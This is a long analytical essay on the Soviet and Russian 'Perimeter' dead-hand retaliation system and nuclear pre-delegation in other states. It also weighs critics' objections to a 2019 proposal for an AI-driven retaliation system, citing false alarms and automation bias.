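In peacetime, Soviet strategic forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command", which connected the channels that would carry the order. According to Podvig, if an attack was suspected, a duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". The command did not launch anything, so they could send it on evidence too weak to justify a war.

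The leaders would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They could still choose not to retaliate. One participant in the Soviet missile programme told Podvig that the leaders might not have responded to a single missile, or even a single explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

The preliminary command also covered the possibility that the leaders would die while they waited. It authorised at least one reserve command post to order the launch itself if sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the post had lost contact with both the political leaders and the central command post of the General Staff. The sensors apparently measured ground tremors and other effects of nuclear blasts.

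According to Blair, the message that activated the system contained part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. Until the General Staff sent it, its recipients had neither the authority nor the means to fire, while American commanders with advance authority had both every day. The Soviet method therefore gave much better protection against a rogue officer in peacetime. Perimeter protected the government during a crisis, or in the minutes between warning and impact, but only if the leaders had issued the preliminary command. A surprise attack that killed them first would have left the reserve post with no authority to fire.

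Perimeter's own task was to carry the order. The reserve post might outlast the country's telephone lines and radio masts, so it would send its order through command rockets, which served the same purpose as the American ones in Missouri. In Blair's account, a buried low-frequency antenna transmits the order to rocket sites up to 600 miles away. The rockets record it, launch themselves and fly over the missile fields, broadcasting for about 30 minutes. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* puts the broadcast at 20 to 50 minutes and says the signal could probably reach submarines and bombers too.

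The rockets had to outlast the missiles they commanded. Korobushin said that their silos could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. Kataev told Hines that the Soviet Union placed the rockets near the missile fields but not inside them, and shielded them heavily against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Each rocket served a particular group of missiles.

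At the last step, the signal went directly to the silos, where missiles could launch without any action by the local crew. A launch therefore did not depend on officers in the field surviving or obeying. Kataev added that planners expected the missiles to be aimed by then at economic targets and infrastructure rather than enemy missiles, so the retaliation would have fallen largely on places where people live and work.

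### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair later reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the Perimeter system, and American officials confirmed important details.

The General Staff began the exercise by sending an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site near the Volga. The rocket was an SS-20, a type that normally carried warheads aimed at Europe or Asia. Once within radio range of missile fields in Kazakhstan, it relayed the order from space. An SS-18, the heaviest Soviet intercontinental missile, then left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka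 peninsula in the Far East.

The test was strong evidence that the rockets worked, because one transmitter had launched a missile through a rocket in flight without using the normal chain of command. It was much weaker evidence about what would have caused the station to send the order in a war. There were no nuclear explosions for the sensors to detect that day and the General Staff still existed, so the organisers must have simulated or skipped those conditions. Blair's account does not establish whether a person at the station approved the order.

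### How automatic was it?

All accounts agree that several parts of the system were automatic. Sensors registered explosions, rockets broadcast the launch order, and missiles could fire with no action by their crews. The dispute is over whether a person or a machine controlled the step between the sensors and the rockets, which determined whether the government was dead and the country should retaliate.

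Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". Electronic devices would detect the broken communications and the nearby explosions, and the system would then produce the launch order itself. The Independent reported the next day that other specialists found the claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

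People had a larger role in the system that the journalist David Hoffman described in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In an interview reproduced by Daily Kos (2009), he said that three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow, with a checklist of three conditions. They had to confirm that the system was switched on, that they had lost all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, they were "empowered to launch". Hoffman said Soviet planners had also drawn up a version without the officers but abandoned it as too risky.

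Hoffman's version relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear communications. Podvig also relies on Yarynich's 2003 book for the conditions at the reserve post, so their agreement is not fully independent.

Blair's and Hoffman's accounts differ less than the labels "doomsday machine" and "human decision" suggest, since both put a few people in a bunker. If the machine cannot proceed until those people perform a mechanical step, they can refuse, whatever their orders are. But if they must launch once they have confirmed three conditions, they have almost no discretion. The main question is whether their instructions allowed them to do nothing when all the conditions held. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom they had.

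#### What the Soviet witnesses said

Four of the men Hines and his colleagues interviewed gave detailed but conflicting accounts of something more extreme, a trigger that would launch the command rockets with no person involved.

| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | It existed and needed nobody to press a button, but it was off except in a crisis |
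| Kataev | Senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department | Leaders would release a block, after which sensors would launch the rockets |
| Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine and strategy | The idea was too dangerous, and the Soviet Union did not develop it in practice |
| Surikov | Former deputy director of the main missile research institute | He designed it, and Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

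The sharpest conflict is between the accounts of Korobushin and Surikov. In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines that the system was in place "right now". Nine months later Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the trigger, with its seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that the director of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved it. He said Akhromeev then turned it down on Korobushin's recommendation. Hines could not ask Akhromeev, who had died in 1991.

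Surikov's story has some weight because he was describing the failure of his own project, and he named the people who had supported it and the man who stopped it. Korobushin brought up the system while arguing that Carter's directive on striking the Soviet leadership "would have been futile", and an unstoppable retaliation would support that argument. But he was also in a good position to know what equipment the rocket forces had. Perhaps Akhromeev rejected Surikov's design and the military installed another, but no witness mentions a second design.

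Kataev's testimony is less direct evidence than it first appears. When he said that the system was "definitely operational by the early 1980s", he was answering a question about the missiles, and nobody disputes that those were operational by then. His description of the trigger also differs from the other evidence on Perimeter. He placed sensors and an automatic trigger at each command rocket, whereas Blair and Podvig describe a central station or post, and he did not mention any check that contact with the leaders had failed. He may have been describing a proposal, or a part of the system that the others did not know about.

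Kataev and Korobushin also can't be counted as independent witnesses. Hines and colleagues tried to interview people alone so that they would not influence or intimidate each other, but Kataev took part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Kataev's office.

Danilevich's testimony survives on tape, so it is a better record than the notes of the other three interviews, but it is inconsistent. He first told Hines and colleagues that "they built this system with missiles", which would signal the remaining weapons to fire after seismic activity showed a massive hit. Hines then pointed out that in the American system a person had to press a button to launch the rocket. Danilevich agreed and said the signal went out automatically after that. Asked again about a system that could retaliate with all the leaders dead, he said it could cause an accidental nuclear war and that "this idea was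 rejected". The most natural reading is that the Soviet Union built the rockets and the automatic relay but did not automate the decision to launch.

Iurii Kirshin, another retired general, told Hines that Danilevich would be better informed than Korobushin, because the General Staff kept its most sensitive planning from the rocket forces. But this does not settle the matter, because Hines had asked him about doctrine, such as first and limited strikes. A strategist may know why leaders rejected an idea without knowing everything engineers had installed.

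#### What the documents add

Soviet documents from the time are better evidence than memories from the 1990s. Podvig cites several about a plan to switch on a fully automatic mode in a "threatening period" and tell the adversary that it was on. In one from 1985, Oleg Belyakov, the Central Committee's head of military industry, complained that this extremely important proposal had not received proper attention. He is unlikely to have written that if the automatic system had already been in service. Kataev worked in the same part of the Central Committee, which may explain why he knew the proposal so well.

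Podvig concludes from the documents that the plan lacked support among the leaders and that the command system never operated in this mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide after contact with the leaders was lost.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a somewhat different automatic design. Leaders could have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and its command station would then have launched the rockets by itself unless it received an order to stop within a set period. The leaders could have cancelled the launch after a false alarm, but only if they were alive and could get a message through. The designers had to consider that the cancellation might fail. By all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed this version.

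Burr and Savranskaya noted in 2009 that the historian Steven Zaloga and Blair disagreed, holding that the system had gone into service with an automatic trigger. The evidence now favours Podvig. Engineers designed a dead hand in the strict sense, some officials wanted it, and the Soviet Union built and tested the command rockets. The claim that it also installed the automatic trigger rests mainly on Korobushin and Kataev, and even Korobushin said the system was not on.

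### How a false trigger could happen

Requiring two conditions can protect against an accident because both would have to go wrong together, but how much it protects depends on whether the failures are independent. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.

Suppose that in a crisis, with the system switched on, the chance of losing contact with the leaders through an ordinary fault is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the sensors falsely reporting nuclear explosions is 1 in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product, 1 in 10 million.

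If a single event with odds of 1 in 50,000 can cause both, the total risk rises to about 1 in 50,000, roughly 200 times what it was. Better sensors that made false readings ten times rarer would barely help, because the shared cause would be as likely as before and the total would still be about 1 in 50,000. Engineers look for such shared causes with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

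An earthquake might have triggered the system by accident, because it can shake seismic sensors and cut cables at the same time. When Hines asked Korobushin about earthquakes, he answered only that the system was off outside a crisis. That makes an accident less likely, but the risk during a crisis depends largely on how the sensors were combined. Korobushin spoke of a "combination" of light, radioactivity and pressure, which an earthquake could not produce. Kataev listed light, seismic shock, radiation *or* atmospheric density, and if any one of these was enough, a strong tremor might have met the condition.

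Retaliation could also have been a mistake even if the sensors were right. If a single missile launched by accident had destroyed the centre of Moscow, the explosion and the loss of contact would both have been real, and the reserve post's two conditions would have been met. Had the leaders survived, they might have held back after one explosion. With the decision left to the reserve post, only a requirement for many explosions, or an officer willing to wait, would have prevented a general war.

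An officer reduces the risk only if he has information that does not come from the system's instruments. If he rejected nine out of ten false triggers, the risk in the example would fall from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000. He might do so if he could reach another headquarters by radio or knew the crisis had been easing. Officers sealed in a bunker with the three items on Hoffman's checklist would have little reason to doubt those items.

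Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers usually estimate a probability that small by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, and the result is far too low if they have overlooked a cause that those failures share.

### Whether a backup lets leaders wait

Yarynich argued that Perimeter restrained Soviet leaders because they could respond to signs of an attack by issuing the preliminary command and waiting, instead of launching at once. If the warning was false, as it was in September 1983, no missiles would fall and no war would begin.

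Unlike deterrence, this benefit does not depend on what the enemy knows. The backup could be worth having even if it rarely calmed leaders. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one crisis in 100 produces a convincing false warning, and that leaders without a backup would launch on one such warning in ten. They would start a war by mistake in one crisis out of 1,000. With a 1 in 50,000 risk of a false trigger, the backup would reduce the total danger if it prevented more than one in 50 of those launches.

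The Soviet command procedure supports Yarynich's argument to some extent. Podvig finds that it allowed leaders to put off a decision until they had proof of an attack, and that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". But Perimeter was only one reason leaders could wait. Hardened silos, several reserve command posts and the small number of targets the Soviet Union needed to hit also made waiting easier.

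The backup could calm the leaders only if they also knew about it and believed in it. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that after the 1972 exercise the political leadership ignored nuclear strategy and "never really asked what we were doing". If he was right, the General Secretary might have learned what Perimeter could do from an officer on the telephone, with a few minutes left to decide.

Even with Perimeter, the military acted as though it needed to launch quickly. According to Podvig, in the early 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, and strengthened its forces so that missiles could launch even after warheads had hit neighboring silos. Leaders would still have waited for the first explosions, but not for the attack to end. Korobushin boasted both that no one needed to press a button and that missiles were ready to launch in 60 seconds. Danilevich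 thought automatic retaliation no longer made any difference, because better warning and faster missiles gave leaders time to gather and decide.

Waiting was also risky, because the preliminary command that let leaders postpone the decision removed the physical barrier to a launch and gave a reserve post authority to act. The longer they waited, the longer the country depended on the post's sensors, communications and crew. The risk was probably worth taking during a warning that lasted half an hour, but it would have been much harder to accept in a crisis that lasted weeks, especially if conventional attacks were already cutting communications.

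Perimeter would have done more for stability if the United States had known about it. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain to Washington that its command system was built around delayed retaliation and protection against decapitation. Americans might not have believed an explanation, since they had been very sceptical of the Soviet pledge in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. But without one, an American planner who thought in 1984 that a strike on Moscow could paralyse the Soviet arsenal had little reason to change his mind. Blair's article describing the system in detail to the American public appeared nearly two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

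## After 1991: what Russia and the United States kept, and what other nuclear states chose

Russia kept Perimeter after the Soviet Union dissolved, but Russian officials said little about it for twenty years. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was still on combat duty. Most other claims about it come from rumours, largely in the Western press, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). Ryabikhin repeats one rumour, that artificial intelligence software runs the system's central component, but calls it unconfirmed.

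He also explains that Russia would need Perimeter if an enemy killed two of the three men who can send launch codes. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, and missile forces normally need a code from at least two of them before they may fire.

### The command post in the mountain

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) gives the best evidence of recent work on the system. The Danish investigative outlet worked with The Sunday Times and the Russian group Dossier Center to collect more than two million military procurement documents, and they traced purchases for Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. The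 Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers and purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021.

The journalists confirmed a large upgrade, but "reactivated" is probably wrong. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, says that Russia never deactivated the system. He cites a poster that the Dossier Center found, which gives the history of the unit that runs the post. Construction began in 1982 and continued under Russian presidents. A Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the post went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials, which seems to contradict Podvig. Both could be right if only the new equipment entered service in 2023. The mountain is one of several reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft.

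The most serious new claim comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in a military newspaper that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky (2026) explains in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that an officer makes the final decision in the automated mode, while the automatic mode, once the leaders had switched it on, would be a dead hand in the strict sense. Khodorkovsky also reports that a new command rocket, a version of the Yars mobile missile, was planned for 2025 at the latest, but the plan does not prove that it was delivered.

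Podvig says the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s, which goes further than his 2006 statement, quoted by The Insider, that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". He may mean that the procedure could always have run without an officer, though nobody used it that way. Khalin is well placed to know what the equipment can do, but he has reason to praise his own work and described only a technical capability. Nobody has produced evidence that a Russian leader has ever switched on the automatic mode.

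Podvig doubts that the officer in the mountain matters much if his orders leave him no discretion. However, one of Podvig's examples suggests that officers do not always follow the procedure. The Rocket Forces' command centre once mistakenly sent a preliminary command, the order that makes a launch physically possible. One missile division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error and did not. The incident also shows that a mistake could trigger the step that is supposed to require the country's leaders. Podvig worries more about automation at that earlier point, where computers assess the warning data.

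Russia's reasons for spending so much on the mountain are less clear. *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Yesina, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, quotes two foreign specialists. One thought Russia feared growing American capabilities, and the other pointed to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. The United States first used those bombs there in 2025, well after purchases had peaked, so they cannot explain the construction. A worry about medium-range missiles fits the dates better, because in 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty banning land-based ones. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* describes Russian fears that such missiles would return to Europe, and notes that a former rocket forces commander discussed Perimeter in an interview at about that time. But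 the military must have planned the work earlier, and Podvig sees no sign of new fear. He regards a command post that can survive an attack as a normal part of any nuclear force.

### Threats and doctrine

Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, but Russian politicians and state media now use it in threats. On 31 July 2025, during an online quarrel with President Trump, Dmitry Medvedev told him to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while joking that it did not exist. Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, did not say how the system worked or whether it was on. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's remarks.

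Mikhail Khodarenok, a colonel and military commentator, made a more explicit boast on Russian state television, saying that no enemy would ever escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leaders (Tyulyubaeva 2026, *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of Russia's "Perimeter" System*). In December 2026, *Insurance against apocalypse*, from the Belarusian state outlet SB News, dismissed the Sunday Times report as propaganda but called Perimeter's existence "a confirmed fact". These statements are poor evidence about the equipment, since Russia benefits if enemies think retaliation is certain, but they make the fallback known, as deterrence requires.

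Perimeter may also let leaders wait for proof of an attack, but Russian policy on waiting has become less clear. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for its territory. In 2024 it widened this to cover a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain. In a 2019 post on his website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, he wrote that outsiders do not know whether Russia has adopted launch on warning, but that geography leaves its leaders too little time to rely on it.

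### What is public about the United States

Much less is public about American pre-delegation today. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares procedures in all nine nuclear states and reports that the air-defence command lost its advance authority in 1992. By then this authority covered only the use of low-yield defensive weapons over the United States, Canada and their waters, and the commander had to keep trying to reach civilian leaders.

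The broader delegation to senior commanders is dated from 1957 to 1968, though 1968 is probably only where the released documents end. American law still lets a president delegate powers, so a secret delegation today could be lawful, but the released documents do not show whether one exists.

In one publicly known move towards tighter control, the US Navy fitted its missile submarines in about 1997 with locks that need a code from outside the submarine. A captain who loses contact with his superiors can no longer fire with only his crew's agreement. The United States also protects the line of succession. The vice president has a separate set of codes, and since 1980 one cabinet member has stayed away whenever the other leaders gather in one place.

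### Britain's sealed letters

Britain's submarines, which now carry all its nuclear weapons, still have no such locks. The defence ministry says a launch requires so many people to act together that a lock would serve no purpose. Only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, but may secretly appoint up to three ministers as "nuclear deputies", who would take over in a fixed order. Britain dropped this arrangement after the Cold War and restored it in 2001. During the Cold War, the air force's Strike Command could also retaliate on its own authority if a nuclear attack had taken place and no deputy could be reached.

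If the whole government is gone, the submarine commanders turn to the letters of last resort. Since 1972 each prime minister has written four of these, one for each commander. According to Lewis and Tertrais, past prime ministers could choose among four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place yourself under allied command. Only the third leaves the decision to the commander, although Lewis and Tertrais count the letters as pre-delegation. With the first two, the prime minister has already decided whether to retaliate.

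A prime minister who thinks it would be wrong to kill millions of people after deterrence has failed can order the submarines not to fire without weakening deterrence, because an enemy who cannot read the letter still has to fear retaliation. In the model given earlier, *r* stays the same while *H* falls to zero. This works only as long as nobody outside learns what the prime minister wrote.

France relies more on successors. The president of the Senate takes over if the president dies, and the government as a whole comes next. A separate emergency procedure is secret, and each president may reportedly name a person of last resort. If normal communications fail, vehicles spread across the country can raise antennas on balloons to send the order.

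### Pakistan and India

Pakistani law allows broad delegation. Under a 2010 act, the prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, the body of civilians and officers that controls the arsenal. After consulting it, he may delegate his powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military office that manages nuclear weapons. They may then pass the powers on "to any employee". In the early 2000s, Pakistani planners said they did not intend to delegate at all.

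Pakistani officials say the line of succession reaches a military officer only at the "seventh level", after six civilians. Lewis and Tertrais cite a private source from 2013 for this. This order may understate the army's influence, since officers hold about half the seats on the committee that would decide on nuclear use. Pakistan also has strong physical safeguards. The strategic forces do not control warheads in peacetime, and a former official says three people each hold part of the code that unlocks a weapon.

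The dispute is mainly about Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which Pakistan first tested in 2011 and intends for use against advancing Indian tanks. Critics argue that Pakistan would have to let local commanders fire it, because Indian troops could overrun the launchers or jam their radios before an order arrived. Pakistani officials say the top leadership keeps control. The 2010 act permits such delegation, but no public evidence shows that a field commander holds this authority. The pressure to delegate comes mostly from the speed of battle, as it did for American air defence in 1956, and would exist even if Pakistan's leaders were perfectly safe.

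India has prepared replacements in case its leaders are killed. The prime minister makes the final decision on nuclear use. In January 2003 the government announced that it had arranged "alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes in all eventualities", and an official later confirmed that these would apply after a decapitation strike. India has no constitutional line of succession to its prime minister, and the names of the replacements are not public.

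India has long feared losing civilian control too, and for years civilian agencies kept the warheads until the leaders ordered their use. A 2017 military doctrine describes the Strategic Forces Command as controlling all warheads and missiles. If that is accurate, India has given its officers more access to the weapons but, as far as is known, no authority to use them.

### China's single commander

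China had good reason to delegate, because its force has always been much smaller than the American one and until recently consisted almost entirely of land-based missiles. Yet under the rules described in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026), only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Its high command also practises sending orders straight to launch units, so it could still order a launch after losing the headquarters in between, without having given those headquarters any launch authority.

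Lewis and Tertrais found no procedure for the sudden loss of the leader and expect such a loss to cause a succession crisis. When they wrote, the second-ranking man in the party was not on the commission, and the commission's vice-chairmen were officers outside the party's top committee. The visible arrangements suggest that the party fears losing control of the army more than it fears a delay in retaliation, though a secret plan may exist.

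Missile submarines make that control harder, because a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads. The Pentagon has reported since 2020 that China is moving towards launch on warning. Launch on warning could save the missiles from an attack and still leave the decision to one man, if he is alive and reachable in the first minutes.

### Whether fear of decapitation leads to delegation

Nobody can measure these fears directly. The entries below are judgements based on each state's geography, forces and safeguards.

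| State | Fear of a leadership strike | Fear of its own officers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High in the Cold War, probably lower now | Moderate; most weapons need codes | Many successors; current pre-delegation unknown |
| Russia | High; little warning time | High; forces cannot fire until unlocked | Reserve posts with conditional authority |
| Britain | High; small country, few submarines | Low; no outside code | Deputies, then sealed letters |
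| Pakistan | High; India is close and stronger | Mixed; officers share power, but codes are split | Successors; legal power to delegate, use unknown |
| India | Moderate; larger territory | High in the past; civilians held warheads | Alternate chains of command |
| China | High; much smaller force than its rival | High; one man decides | No known successor; mobile missiles and submarines |

China and the Soviet Union both count against the idea that fear of decapitation leads directly to delegation. Soviet leaders feared for their lives in the early 1980s and still did not adopt the automatic trigger. Most of these states prepared some fallback, but its form seems to depend more on how far leaders trusted their officers. Britain, which trusts its crews most, may leave them the decision, while China trusts its officers least and gives them no authority to decide. This pattern is only suggestive,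 because there are just six states and trust is judged partly from the safeguards themselves.

A state needs delegation only if it would lose its weapons before a new leader could take charge and reach them. Submarines at sea can survive for weeks, and some mobile missiles may also survive an attack, so a state that has them can wait for a successor. Lewis and Tertrais think a surprise attack that completely disarmed a country is so unlikely for most nuclear states that they could accept slower, more collective decisions.

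Waiting for a successor fails if none appears or if he cannot contact the submarines. Britain and the United States have similar submarines but dealt with this problem differently. One attack could destroy the British state, and Britain gave its captains written instructions and the means to carry them out. The United States has more successors and more ways to send an order, and it made its captains depend on a code from outside the submarine.

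Secrecy weakens any such comparison, because a state may delegate while denying it. In 1964, anyone relying on public statements would have believed Johnson and wrongly listed the United States among the countries that had not delegated.

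## 2019 onward: the proposal to let AI order retaliation

In August 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued publicly that the United States might need a machine that would order retaliation by itself, an idea Soviet leaders had secretly rejected. Lowther taught deterrence strategy at a research institute in Louisiana, and McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

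Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, began by noting that the time to decide was shrinking. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to arrive, but missiles had cut the warning to about 30 minutes at most, and new Russian and Chinese weapons would shorten it further. A RAND engineer they quoted thought a hypersonic cruise missile, flying at about five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, so radar may miss them. An enemy could use them first, to destroy parts of the command network.

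The president would soon have too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and get the order out. An enemy who believed this might expect a surprise attack to go unanswered, so deterrence would weaken.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies and found drawbacks in each. Forces that could survive a first strike would let the president wait, but the country would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It would also have to redesign a modernisation plan costing $494 billion over ten years, for instance by moving land-based missiles from silos onto roads and railways. Attacking first, on intelligence that an enemy was about to strike, might save American lives but was "antithetical to American values". Stationing missiles close to Russia and China would put their leaders under the same time pressure and might lead them to negotiate, but if either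 refused, an arms race would follow.

The fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

The article is more cautious than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, and they admitted that AI had failed many times and that respected experts feared losing control of it. They expected it to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree" and said the choice of remedy was not their main concern.

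### Two different machines

Lowther and McGiffin said their system would differ from Perimeter because it would itself assess the incoming attack. Field (2019) points out in *Strangelove redux* that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. It would be closer to automated launch on warning than to a dead hand, since it could fire while the president was alive and within reach.

Lowther later proposed a system closer to a dead hand. In an interview for Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), he suggested that presidents decide in advance how to respond to possible attacks and that engineers program those decisions into the system, which would respond automatically "if the system lost contact with the president". Lowther said that Perimeter does the same, although the best evidence is that the Soviet Union never ran it that way.

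The case for the 2019 machine depends on people being too slow to decide, while the 2025 version makes sense only if there may be no one left with the authority to do so.

Lowther's best argument is that presidents are unprepared. He said that no president since Reagan had taken part in a nuclear war game, so a president might first think seriously about nuclear weapons with five minutes to decide. A choice made calmly beforehand could well be better. But this is an argument for rehearsal, which does not require a machine. A president could give instructions to officers in advance, as Eisenhower did, or leave them in a sealed letter, as British prime ministers do. The machine would be used for the hardest part, identifying which of the rehearsed situations had actually arisen.

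### Faster decisions and surviving submarines

O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that the new weapons had changed much less than Lowther and McGiffin thought. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they cannot tell where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, might destroy a port but could not reach Offutt Air Force Base, the inland command headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could hit Washington with little warning, but that had been true since the Cold War.

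Stealthy missiles are also a weak reason for faster decisions. If radar misses the missile, the first warning is the explosion, so a computer that decides in one second has no advantage over a president who takes six minutes. Better sensors would help against such a missile, but they would help a president too.

Other critics argued that the United States does not need to respond quickly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country whose forces can survive a first strike can always retaliate, so it can tolerate some loss of warning time. American submarines at sea give the United States that ability. Lowther and McGiffin objected that a second strike means a first one has already happened. But launching on warning would not stop the missiles already in flight. It would mainly save American land-based missiles from being destroyed in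 their silos.

Submarines preserve the weapons, but their captains need a code from outside, so a submarine may be unable to fire if its government is dead. Submarines are therefore a better answer to Lowther's first machine than to his second. To protect the ability to order a launch, O'Brien suggested measures such as mobile command posts, spare communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also suggested British-style letters for submarine captains, but the captains would need to hold the code themselves, which would defeat the purpose of requiring it from outside.

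In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, former State Department nuclear policy official Chris McGuire said that the United States had planned extensively for a decapitation strike and could trust its officers to obey a launch order, so removing people from the process would add substantial risk for very little benefit. He thought automation might suit Russia better because its leaders trust their forces less. However, Soviet leaders also distrusted their forces and still rejected the automatic trigger.

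McGuire was less confident about the submarines themselves. He feared that AI would make them much easier to find, perhaps within five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who had handled arms control at the National Security Council, did not expect this soon, but said that even a 10 percent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. If McGuire is right, the main reason for not hurrying weakens.

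### The false alarm of September 1983

Field uses a Soviet false alarm to show why people should stay involved, as do Depp and Scharre (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. Podvig gives the fullest account. On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to produce a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong.

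The operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm the launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not start a war with only a few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier, was not yet reliable. Investigators reportedly concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

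Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated" in the popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, which was used to receiving alarms. There is no evidence that anyone there was ready to treat this one as real, and they would probably have recognised the mistake without Petrov. Even if they had believed it, they would at most have sent the preliminary command, and the leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions.

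The popular version supports keeping a person at the screen, while Podvig's supports a procedure that never launches on a warning alone. The machine proposed in 2019 would have removed both protections. Lowther's later version of the machine might still require more than a warning, but his description does not make clear whether it would wait for explosions.

Lowther cites another false alarm to show how little time a president might have. In 1979 a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski had two minutes to verify the report and four more to wake Carter and get a decision. With a minute left, the aide called back to say it was a mistake. The case also counts against Lowther's 2019 proposal, because a system that responded in seconds would have left no time for the second call.

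A Soviet false alarm in 1978 also took time to correct. According to Podvig, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the computer in training mode while showing the equipment to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received an alarm about a missile attack from China, and a lower command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

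Soviet operators knew their warning systems were unreliable, so they were quick to suspect a fault. A more accurate system could weaken that habit. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator, they believed the warning without any other evidence, and afterwards they told the researchers that there had been some.

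### Written conditions and trained models

David Hoffman described Perimeter as relying on a checklist of three conditions. Engineers can work through every combination of such conditions and ask what could produce each one by accident. They may overlook a cause, such as an earthquake, but once they think of it they can tell what the system will do.

To train a model, engineers collect many examples, usually labelled with the right answers, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it is very hard to reconstruct from the numbers. For this reason, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a launch system built on machine learning could be riskier than one with hard-coded rules.

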